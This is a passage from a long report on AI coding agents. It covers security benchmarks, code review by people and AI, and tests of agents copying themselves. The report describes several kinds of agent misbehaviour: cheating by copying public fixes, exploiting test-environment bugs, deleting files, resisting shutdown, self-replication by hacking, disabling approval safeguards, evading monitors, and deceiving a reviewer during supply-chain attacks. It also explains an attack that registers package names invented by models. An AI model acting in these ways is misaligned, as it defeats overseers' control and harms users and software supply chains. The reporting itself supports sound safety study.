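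| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 67.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 47.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 50.3% |

The share of working solutions that were secure rose during 2026, from about 14% with Opus 4.6 to about 42% with Fable 5.1. The last column shows how often a team that merges whatever passes the functional tests would have merged insecure code. With Fable 5.1, this would have happened on half of the tasks. The share was lower with Sonnet 4 because it more often failed to produce working code, and functional tests would have stopped those failures.

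Patches are not labeled as secure or insecure. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, puts the cost of each secure solution from Fable 5.1 at about $10, 47% less than with Opus 5, and the cost of the human review that the same run would require at about $7,800, because someone would have to read every patch to find the secure ones. This calculation comes from a security company and assumes that reviewers can tell secure patches from insecure ones.

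Small differences in these scores mean little. On a set of this size, one task is worth about half a percentage point. The company published scores of 70.9% and 23.5% for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol in July, then the lower figures in the table in September. It had also revised its scoring earlier in the year. According to Endor Labs' *Recall, not reasoning*, some strong early results, notably for Claude Opus 4.8, were partly due to scoring errors and cheating by the agents.

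Agents can cheat because the repairs are public. An agent can look through the project's history, download the repaired version, find a repaired copy among the installed packages or reproduce the repair from its training data. Compagna describes a process that screens for cheating by searching the agent's record for suspicious actions and comparing its patch with the official repair. A language model then examines each suspicious case. The process found 38 cases of cheating by Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, and none by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol.

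Cases are hard to judge when the agent took no suspicious action. One of Codex's patches matched the official repair character for character, but it consisted of two lines that could hardly have been written differently. In FastAPI, another framework for web services, Codex's patch contained 11 of the 15 lines in the official repair. The screening model classified this patch as independent work with medium confidence, because a competent programmer would use the same standard tools. That is plausible, but nobody can rule out that a model remembers a well-known repair, which it could not do with private code.

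The FastAPI patch also shows how much security results depend on which tests are used. If a request doesn't declare what kind of data it contains, the official version does not treat it as JSON, a common data format, but Codex's version does. Codex's version still passed the security tests, although Compagna notes that its approach to security differs from the official one.

A solution that passes has therefore resisted a particular list of attacks. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) presents a largely automatic way to write scenarios and attacks in the style of BaxBench. On the original scenarios, its attacks matched or outdid those written by security experts, which lowered BaxBench's upper limit on how secure the models' code could be. The method also produced 40 new scenarios at three levels of difficulty.

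### Why the scores differ so much

Scores on BaxBench look much better than scores on SusVibes. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* reports results from October 2026 for three ways of running a model on BaxBench's 28 scenarios, each with and without security guidance. Between 65% and 91% of the working applications withstood every attack.

Differences between the tasks explain much of the contrast. BaxBench asks for a new, self-contained application and covers 13 types of security weakness. SusVibes covers 79, and all its tasks come from places where someone has already made a security mistake. Neither figure is a general rate at which AI writes insecure code. A team that mostly builds small new services might expect a result closer to BaxBench's, while one that changes the login code of an old system should worry more about the SusVibes result.

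An application's framework also affects its security. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked the two agents to build the same web application, with user accounts, file uploads and administrator controls, and left the security settings up to them. They then ran 33 attacks on the applications from 12 sessions. The overall scores depended mostly on the framework used. A framework that blocks a common attack by default protects an application even if the person or model that wrote the code never considered that attack.

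A team can also tell the agent to write secure code, an instruction that many tests deliberately leave out. Such instructions help, but they can leave fewer applications working. In the October experiment, a model called directly, without an agent, wrote 26 working applications, of which 17 were secure. With a reminder written to match BaxBench's attacks, apparently 18 of 21 working applications were secure. The secure share rose from 65% to 86%, but the number of secure applications rose by only one because fewer applications worked. Security requirements drawn from a general knowledge base did better, with 23 of 27 secure. This result is more useful to a team, which can't know in advance which attacks a reminder should match. However, it comes from 28 scenarios, and the general requirements didn't outperform the reminder in every set-up.

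Zhao and colleagues had less success with Sonnet 4. Their agent already received a general reminder to consider security. Naming the exact type of weakness in each task raised the share of solutions that were both working and secure from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent instead chose the likely weaknesses from a list before writing code, that share was 14.5%, but the share of working solutions fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. The agent picked about seven types per task, although there was only one on average, and often missed the right one.

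Whether the advice fits the task can matter more than whether the model gets any. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tests a method that identifies the particular risks of a task and then gives the model guidance on them. On a set of C++ tasks, a small Qwen model wrote safe code 94.4% of the time with this guidance and 14.1% of the time with guidance on randomly chosen weaknesses. For Java, the figures were 95.8% and 66.9%. On BaxBench, the method gave the best balance between function and security in all three programming languages tested, again with a modest loss of function. These results suggest that the models can often avoid a flaw once guidance directs them to it.

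### From a flaw in the laboratory to a loss in use

Code can fail a security test even if no attacker could reach it. The slow password check matters on a public login page, but much less on a tool that five employees use inside a closed network. BaxBench comes closer to real use because its attacks go through the application's network interface, but the application runs in an isolated test environment with no other defenses in front of it. In the shop, a payment provider that refuses to refund more than the price of an order would limit the damage from a flaw in the refund service. A scanner or a reviewer might also catch the flaw before release.

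Flaws in separate services can also combine. One service might reveal which customers have accounts, and another might allow unlimited password guesses on the assumption that nobody has such a list. A benchmark that attacks one application at a time would count two flaws, one of them minor, and miss that an attacker could use the list from the first service to guess passwords on the second.

SusVibes and BaxBench also do not test repeated editing. They start every task from a fresh copy and score the result once, while a live service may go through hundreds of changes, each building on the last. Fahim and colleagues included three tasks in which SelfEvolve had to use a function it had written earlier, and 14 of the 15 runs passed. This is encouraging for short chains of working code, but the experiment did not cover security.

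Edits can remove a protection as well as fail to add one. For example, the dummy calculation in Django's password check looks unnecessary, so an agent asked to make logins faster could delete it. The functional tests would still pass, and the next agent to work on the function would find no sign that the protection had existed.

The number of flaws in a service depends on how quickly changes add them and how quickly later changes or repairs remove them. If each change adds an average of *a* flaws, and each existing flaw has a chance *r* of being removed with every change, the number of flaws levels off at *a*/*r*, where additions and removals balance. For example, if one change in 50 adds a flaw and each flaw has a 0.1% chance of removal per change, the service ends up with about 20 flaws. If it starts with none and the team merges 100 changes a day, it would have about 17 after 20 working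 days.

The numbers are invented, but the formula shows why a benchmark score for single changes can't predict how secure a service will be after a year. Halving the rate at which agents add flaws would halve the total, but if nobody read the code any more and flaws survived twice as long, the total would return to its original level.

### Packages that do not exist

Some risks come from code that the agent never wrote, such as the packages that developers install by name from public registries. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) note in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* that a model that writes code can recommend a package that does not exist. For the refund service, it might suggest "euro-refund-rounding", which sounds plausible because it resembles the names of real packages.

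An invented package name is harmless at first because the installation fails, the tests cannot run, and the agent or a person corrects the name. But many public registries let anyone register an unused name. An attacker could ask popular models for code, collect the invented names that come up repeatedly, and publish a malicious package under one of them. The installation would then succeed, so no installation error would expose the mistake, and the functional tests would also pass if the package rounded euros correctly.

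The attack depends on models repeating an invented package name. If each request produced a different name, an attacker would have to register an enormous number of packages to catch anyone. The attack also depends on what the agent may do without asking. Jha and colleagues divide coding systems into six levels of autonomy, from tools that complete a line of code to agents that start maintenance work on their own. Below the fourth level, a developer still has to act on a bad recommendation. From the fourth level up, the agent can run commands and install packages itself, so the package's code can run on the developer's machine or the build server, with access to any passwords stored there, before there is a change for anyone to review.

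## Experiments on who catches faults: people, tests and AI reviewers

A human reviewer, an automated test or an AI reviewer can stop a faulty change before it goes live. A fair comparison requires knowing what share of faulty changes each one stops and what share of sound changes it blocks. Researchers have measured something close to both for AI reviewers on small programming puzzles. Recent experiments on people mostly recorded opinions and eye movements instead.

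### How many faults people find

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a late 2025 experiment that asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four short pieces of code. One contained four deliberate bugs, two contained two each, and the last had none. The researchers analysed the engineers' ratings of the code and its author, and the number of comments they left, but these measures don't show how many bugs they found. Comments were optional at first, but after some engineers left none on buggy code, the researchers required later participants to leave at least one. The engineers who left no comments may have noticed bugs without mentioning them, especially since nothing was at stake, but in a real review the author would have received no warning.

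*Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025) gives the nearest recent detection rate, though for people writing tests rather than reviewing code. Participants who wrote unit tests by hand for a program with 38 known defects found 3.7 of them on average, about a tenth, and seven people found none. Those who had help from a language model averaged 6.5. Together, the people working by hand found 24 of the 38, so different people caught different defects. If reading code works the same way, a single reviewer misses most faults and a second reviewer is worth having.

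*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites a classification in which only 15% of the changes resulting from review were functional, meaning that they concerned what the program does. Most of the others improved aspects like structure and documentation. Since this is a share of edits, not of faults, it can't show how many faults the reviewers missed.

All of this evidence on reading comes from small pieces of code. Khojah and colleagues gave 32 software practitioners four Python files averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) mentions a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents. At 77 lines in ten minutes, one reader would need about 22 hours to read 10,000 lines. Neither review experiment tested whether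 people miss a larger share of the faults as a change grows.

### Whether an AI label makes people more careful

Khojah and colleagues tested whether reviewers look harder at code they believe an AI wrote. They took code that people had written before AI coding tools were common and labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled passages for up to 60% longer, but their eyes moved across the code in steps of about the same length, which the researchers took to mean that they read no more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score whether anyone found them, so the extra time may or may not have helped.

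At Microsoft, a note saying that the author had used AI had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code or its author. A junior job title lowered both ratings, although the code was identical. Butler and colleagues contrast the AI finding with a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated AI-assisted authors 9% less competent. The lower ratings came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves, whereas nearly all the Microsoft engineers used it to write code.

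The label seems to lose its effect once everyone uses the tools. That is good for authors who disclose their AI use, but teams have little reason to expect labels to make reviewers more careful. However, the Microsoft note named a human author who had used AI as a tool, and some engineers may have overlooked the note. Reviewers might react differently to a change from an agent that worked alone.

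### Approving without reading

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or save an edit. Suppose an agent asks 200 times a day and two of the requests are harmful. A user who approves everything is right 99% of the time and rarely sees a reason to slow down. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests when they are frequent and mostly harmless.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users have reached this point, since a perfectly attentive user would also approve 99% of these requests. Approval rates are therefore a poor measure of how well users supervise an agent. To measure that, researchers would have to plant harmful requests and count how many people refuse them.

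There is better evidence on how having an agent write code affects people's understanding of it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their files directly and showed them each edit to accept or reject. The others used a chatbot that supplied only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, all the students answered 12 questions about their own program while seeing only short extracts of it. They then had 20 minutes to add features, with only the chatbot to help.

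Students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They did somewhat better at adding features because they started from more complete programs. Once the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the first version, the agent users did worse. Students who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less, although weaker or less interested students may have been more inclined to accept edits that way.

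The agent users did worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was predicting how the site would behave if a piece of its code changed, which is arguably the closest of the four to a reviewer's job. The study also used students and an older model, GPT-4.1, and the participants worked on a toy program for only about an hour. The result still gives some experimental support to Bainbridge's concern about operators who supervise work they no longer do.

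### When tests pass and maintainers still refuse

Automated tests run the same way every time, but they check only what someone thought to test. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a real issue from an open-source Python project and the code as it stood before the fix. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the model's patch must pass both the tests that failed before the fix and those that already passed.

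METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI models, had four open-source maintainers review 296 AI-written patches for three of the benchmark's projects to judge whether they were fit to merge. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project, and these four weren't told who or what had written each patch. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after an adjustment for inconsistency among the maintainers.

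METR based that adjustment on 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. When maintainers reviewed these patches again, they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scored 50%. After this correction, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from tests, compared with 35 points before it.

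Whether a human reviewer accepts a change depends partly on who reads it and when. Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their own projects had once merged. Standards may have changed since, and the maintainers lacked the automated checks they normally use. Many of the refusals were probably over details, since the maintainers judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable.

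Maintainers objected to the AI-written patches for three main reasons. Some patches failed to solve the reported problem or contained bugs, and some broke other parts of the project. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers refused more of its patches for poor code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. A clumsy but working refund function would not harm the shop's customers, but it would be harder for the next person to edit. The half of the patches that maintainers would refuse therefore includes some that worked.

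METR also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take a human about 50 minutes if success means passing tests, and about 8 minutes if it means a maintainer's approval. Both figures are rough. Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was the newest model in the comparison, and agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor can respond to objections and try again. Newer models with a chance to revise would probably do better, but their test scores don't measure that improvement.

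Test scores are even less reliable when an agent can interfere with the tests. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment. In one case, its intermediate submissions contained code that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

Tests can also stop working without anyone noticing. Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare platform that coding agents built for an operator with no formal training in software engineering. One audit stopped running but raised no alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so missing checks weren't counted. The operator learned to recreate a known failure to see whether the test caught it. For the refund service, that would mean putting the double-refund bug back and checking that a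 test fails.

### What AI reviewers catch, and what they break

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 contest-style problems and then review their own and each other's drafts. The reviewing model saw the problem and the draft but could not run the code, and it had to return either the draft or a corrected version. The researchers then ran the returned program against hidden tests. In the table, a faulty draft is one that failed those tests.

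| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty drafts repaired | Sound drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Claude repaired more of GPT-5.5's faulty drafts than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5 may have been lenient towards its own work, but Claude was also much better at these problems. Working alone, Claude solved 106 of them. When it reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts instead, 104 passed, at about twice the cost. The two models did equally well on Claude's faulty drafts, which gives no sign of leniency, but ten drafts are too few to settle the question.

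Claude repaired 26 of 33 faulty programs in one case but only 3 of 10 in another, which is the more worrying comparison. The few faults left in a strong model's work may be the hard ones, so a reviewer's success on a weaker model's code is a poor guide to what it will catch in a stronger model's. A reviewer that can rewrite code also does damage. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's sound programs and repaired three faulty ones, leaving the team worse off than with no review. Running tests after the review would catch some of this damage, and letting the reviewer comment but not edit would prevent some of it.

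Contest problems come with all their requirements written down, but a shop's rules are often unwritten. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments, each using five functions with one planted bug per function. Claude found every textbook bug, such as a mishandled leap year, in every run. For bugs that only someone with knowledge of the business could recognise, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, and a panel of four models from three model families showed the same spread. For example, if the shop's contract with its payment provider forbids refunds after 90 days, code that allows them looks sound to a model that has never seen the contract. A human reviewer from another company would miss the bug too, but a colleague who negotiated the contract would catch it. Writing the rule down would help any checker.

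AI reviewers and people also notice different things in real projects. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compares ChatGPT's reviews of 179 pull requests with the comments people had left on them. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the human reviewers' points. It also raised many points that no person had, and about 40% of these were meaningful. The other 60% or so would have taken up someone's time for little benefit. Neither set of comments covers everything that was wrong with the code, but a team that dropped either reviewer would have lost useful comments.

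*Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) reports that an AI reviewer found the planted bugs in all 15 code samples, though these bugs were fairly easy to spot. Nine experienced developers then used it for fifteen days, and four agreed that it saved them time. Others complained of factual errors and of comments on irrelevant parts of the code. The trial predates current models, so these complaints may no longer be typical.

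### The argument for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review*, published in June 2026, the computer scientist Martin Monperrus argues that agents should replace people as routine code reviewers. He claims that agents can already serve every purpose of review more cheaply: finding defects, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of changes. He says developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review. He thinks having agents write code and people review it is a dead end, because the reviewers cannot keep up and will approve whatever looks plausible. Under his proposal, agents would review each other's code, and people would still review high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which someone must be legally accountable.

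Monperrus collects existing evidence and adds no experiment. Much of the evidence is about writing code rather than reviewing it. He cites agents that resolve most SWE-bench tasks, but those scores are based on tests, and maintainers in METR's study rejected about half of the patches that passed. His main sources on review date from 2022 and 2023, before today's agents, so they cannot show whether current agents review as well as people. He cites a 2015 article for the claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code, but no such agents existed then. He offers no measurement for the claim that agents spread knowledge as well as colleagues do.

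His replies to objections are uneven. To the objection that one reviewing agent may miss a fault, he suggests requiring several independent agents to agree. But in his own experiment with Ron and Baudry, programs by different agents failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. He concedes that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a code comment, and that no defense fully solves this. He also calls agent reviews deterministic, but Xiang and colleagues cite research in which models' outputs vary between runs under fixed conditions.

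It is also odd for Monperrus to rely on people to review the most dangerous changes if people who read agents' code provide no real assurance. The best answer is probably that they would read fewer changes and could spend more time on each. That works only if someone sorts the changes correctly. An edit that deleted the dummy calculation from Django's password check, for example, could pass as routine. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes that a named person read the AI's review and decide whether people must also check the change. This would take up some of the time that Monperrus wants to save, but a change would no longer get through just because an agent failed to recognise a risk.

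Monperrus argues more convincingly that human review is weak. Defenders of mandatory review cannot cite a good recent measurement of how many faults people find in agents' changes, and people cannot read code as fast as agents write it. But he hasn't shown that AI reviewers find the faults that people would have found. His proposal may already be reasonable for small, well-specified changes with good tests, but it is much weaker where the requirements are mostly unwritten.

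### What review does besides finding faults

Even an AI reviewer that caught every defect would not give anyone on the team an understanding of the code. Monperrus expects agents to fill this gap by explaining the code on demand. In Balepur's experiment, the agent summarised its work and displayed each edit, yet the students who used it understood their programs less well than those who wrote the code themselves. This counts against Monperrus's remedy. But the agent users' job was to inspect the edits, so keeping people as reviewers may also preserve less understanding than defenders of review hope.

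Someone must also answer for a change after it goes live. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey in which reviewers chose the two situations that would most often make them stop and ask for more information. For AI-written changes, 29.3% chose unclear ownership, compared with 14.6% for changes written by people. Technical reasons such as missing tests were about equally common for both. Respondents were also about twice as likely to ask for a statement that the submitter could explain and maintain the change when it was AI-written. The survey measured stated preferences rather than observed behaviour, but it suggests that many reviewers want a person who can defend the change, and a clean report from another model would not give them one.

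A person can still block AI-written changes without reading the code. The operator of the healthcare platform could not have reviewed its code line by line. Separate agents did, but they came from the same model family as the one that wrote it. She tried each change on a private copy of the system, and nothing reached real users without her approval. The coding agents had no access to production data. Ferris and Bonilla conclude that she kept control by deciding what went live, but this is one case and doesn't show that the platform was secure.

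She could hold back a release if she saw a fault on the private copy, such as a broken scheduling page, but she could not see whether a backup was usable. Several of the monitors meant to detect unusable backups checked only that intermediate steps had taken place. Another monitor wrongly classified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service. Nobody had to approve those repairs, so her control over releases did not help.

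## Tests of whether AI systems copy themselves or release code unasked

The experiments described so far measured how well agents or reviewers did an assigned task. Other researchers test whether an AI system can set up a working copy of itself on another machine, and whether agents attack or alter software when nobody asked them to. Experimenters measure ability by instructing the agent to perform the behavior, and inclination by assigning a different task and checking whether the behavior occurs anyway. An agent that copies itself on request has therefore shown only that it can, not that it is inclined to.

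### What a working copy needs

A copy of an agent needs a model, an agent program and a machine to run on. The copy can include the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine the model's output, or it can send requests to a model hosted on a company's servers. The agent program carries out the model's commands and returns the results. Getting onto a machine requires credentials, such as a password or an access key, or a break-in. Renting one requires money and sometimes proof of identity.

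A copy that relies on a hosted model takes few resources to make, but the company hosting the model can easily cut it off. A copy with its own weights avoids that dependence, but the weights take up a lot of storage. A model with 27 billion weights, small by current standards, fills about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. It also needs a graphics processor (GPU) with a lot of memory to run at a useful speed.

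If researchers supply one of these things, their test can't show whether the agent could have obtained it alone.

### Early tests at Fudan University

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, reports on agents built from two models whose weights anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion). The Llama agent created a live, separate copy of itself in 50% of its trials and the Qwen agent in 90%. OpenAI and Google had given their own, more capable models the lowest risk level for self-replication.

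The same group then tested 32 downloadable models, ten times each (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). They told each agent to replicate itself on a new machine and gave it the credentials for the service that allocates machines. The weights and the scripts for starting the model were already in a folder next to the agent program, and the new machine had a data-centre GPU. The agent had to work out the login procedure, transfer the files, notice that the list of required packages was incomplete, and start both the model and the agent program. A trial succeeded if both were running on the new machine and the copy answered a greeting. Models with more than 30 billion weights had two hours and smaller ones had 40 minutes, to represent the time before a human supervisor would notice.

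Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. Mistral Large and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 succeeded in seven of ten trials. The 14-billion-parameter version, which can run on a mid-range PC, succeeded in three. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate, since seven successes are compatible with any true rate between about 35% and 93%. Still, success correlated with general ability (0.69), and no model with an average score below 39 on LiveBench, a broad benchmark, succeeded.

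The agents also solved some problems on their own. In one trial, the Mistral agent had to work out how to start its model on the new machine. It tried a command, fixed the setting that made it fail, and guessed which file to use. The guess was wrong, so the agent read the file to find out why, then searched until it found the right one.

Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies found so little, even though weaker models could do this, because the companies' agent programs did not bring out the models' full ability. The program Pan's team used made the model state what was still missing and plan three steps ahead before each action, which may well have helped. But the tasks also differed, so a model could fail the companies' tests and still pass Fudan's. According to the team's own comparison, OpenAI's tests included a Bitcoin wallet and Google DeepMind's included access to Google's cloud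 service, while the Fudan agents logged in to a simplified service on a local network with credentials given in the instruction.

All these models came out in 2024 or January 2025, and newer ones are far more capable. The tests showed that an agent with access to its own weights could copy itself to a machine it was allowed to use. Pan and colleagues date this ability to as early as June 2024.

### The claim of unprompted copying

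Pan and colleagues also claim that an agent copied itself without explicit instructions. They placed an upgrade notice on the machine of an agent built on the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Under the notice, the old version would be permanently shut down because of the risk that it would replicate itself. They then told the agent to analyse the notice and "maintain the system's persistent operation and preserve ongoing processes" during the upgrade. The agent reasoned that a shutdown would interrupt the running processes, and it started a full copy of itself on a new server.

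The researchers told the agent to keep operating and didn't mention replication in the instruction, but the file did mention it. An engineer with the same orders might also keep the old version running on a second server until the upgrade was over. The agent chose to copy itself to achieve a goal the researchers had given it, which doesn't show that it would treat copying as an end in itself. Pan and colleagues, however, read the case as a conflict between the agent's long-term goal and human instructions. They describe one case with one model and don't report how often this happens. A stronger test would give the agent unrelated work, leave replication out of every file, and compare many runs with and without a notice of shutdown.

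Their test of shutdown avoidance has a similar weakness. In a single run, they instructed the agent to stop anyone from killing its process, and it did as instructed by setting up a background service that restarted the process. A side effect in another scenario is better evidence of the agent's inclinations. When the new machine had too little disk space for the copy the researchers had requested, the agent deleted existing files to make room, which they had not asked it to do.

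### Testing the parts separately

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, introduced a benchmark called RepliBench in 2025 to detect replication abilities as they emerge. It tests whether agents can find the resources they need, produce working copies and keep those copies active, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian article based on TechCrunch's reporting. The models completed some of the tasks but had trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies running for long. The institute later reported that success on such component tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

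That is a steep rise, but an agent that succeeds at 60% of the component tasks could still complete the whole process far less often. If replication took six independent steps and an agent had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all six in fewer than 5% of attempts. An agent that can retry a failed step would do better. But if it can't do one of the required steps, such as passing an identity check to rent a server, it would never succeed.

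### Breaking into the next machine

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested AI agents that had no credentials for the machine they were meant to copy themselves to. According to its paper, *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*, an agent had to find a weakness in the target machine, take control of the machine, and start a working copy of itself there. Palisade had planted the weaknesses. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the researchers told the agents which machines to attack but not what the weaknesses were.

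An agent built on a Qwen3.6 model with 27 billion weights succeeded in 33% of its attempts, and one on a larger Qwen3.5 model in 6% to 19%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Claude Opus 4, a model from about a year earlier, scored 6% in the same test, according to Albeu.

The 81% is the rate at which Claude installed Qwen's weights, not its own, on the target. Palisade set the test up this way because Claude and GPT are hosted models that cannot reach their own weights. The Claude and GPT runs therefore measured how well a strong model breaks in and sets up a weaker one. Only the Qwen agents made copies that included their own model.

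The copies could then attack other machines. In one run, a Qwen agent moved through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, leaving a copy in each. Palisade also published a simulator that applies the measured success rates and times to an unlimited supply of targets. In it, Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, so the number doubles about every 53 minutes. The simulator apparently treats every copy as equal to Opus in capability, although the copies in the experiment ran Qwen. Palisade calls the result an upper limit.

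Palisade describes its study as the first documented case of self-replication by hacking. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) calls it the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication, which is too broad because the Fudan agents had already made working copies of themselves on machines they could log in to.

In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly accepts that the result is probably a first. But he compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much less alarming results in a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. He adds that sending 100 gigabytes across a network for every new machine would be conspicuous. At one gigabit per second, a common office network speed, each transfer would use the whole connection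 for more than 13 minutes. His objection to easy targets applies even more to the Fudan tests, where the agents didn't have to break in.

### Harder targets and smaller machines

A later AISI test partly addresses the objection about easy targets. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute built a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted route for an attacker. It told models to gain administrative control of the research systems, without further guidance. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

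The models did not have to copy anything, and AISI had disabled their safeguards. A mistake in the network's configuration gave them a better starting position than AISI intended, and one important Windows protection was off. The machines had automated protection, but no security staff watched the network or responded to the attack. O'Reilly's point about monitoring therefore remains unresolved, but it is now harder to argue that AI agents succeed only where someone has left an easy way in.

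Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype virus from researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow. The virus runs its AI model on the GPUs of the computers it infects, so it needs neither a hosted model nor a rented server. It uses the model to work out how to infect more computers.

Anthropic tested much simpler targets, including smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes, which tend to be badly secured. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports the company's results from October 2026. Models with fewer than 30 billion weights could complete many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and stronger models did complete it, but only in tests from which Anthropic had removed some security steps.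 The company estimated that if small models kept improving at their past rate, they would complete the sequence on their own by the end of 2026, and small copies that carry their own weights would follow soon after. It expects such systems to spread slowly.

### What agents do without a request

In the tests of copying and hacking, researchers had asked the AI systems to do those things. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment that began with ordinary programming work instead. Three agents using the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), had to rewrite a shared Python program in another programming language, but their goals conflicted. The agents released self-replicating malware against one another, though Claude did not copy itself to another machine. Anthropic says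 it designed the experiment to mirror behaviour it had already seen in real use. Because the experimenters set up the conflict, the experiment can't show how often agents with compatible instructions would do anything similar.

Developers also report on their models' conduct in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software-security vendor Socket, gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, or about one flag in 1,600 tasks and one in 740. Some of Astra's flagged actions would have removed checks on what an agent can do to a live service. In one case, it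 changed a deployment script to get around a safeguard on the live system. In another, it scheduled an automatic job after turning off the approval required for each action.

The number of flags could have dropped partly because Astra's misbehaviour is harder to notice. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers ask it to. OpenAI believes that Astra is better aligned, but it warns in the card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

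According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI tested Astra before its release in a simulated security exercise, with the cyber classifiers that normally block attacks switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which puts malicious code into software that other people use, on a target outside the scope of the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra deceived the simulated project's reviewer, who then approved the code.

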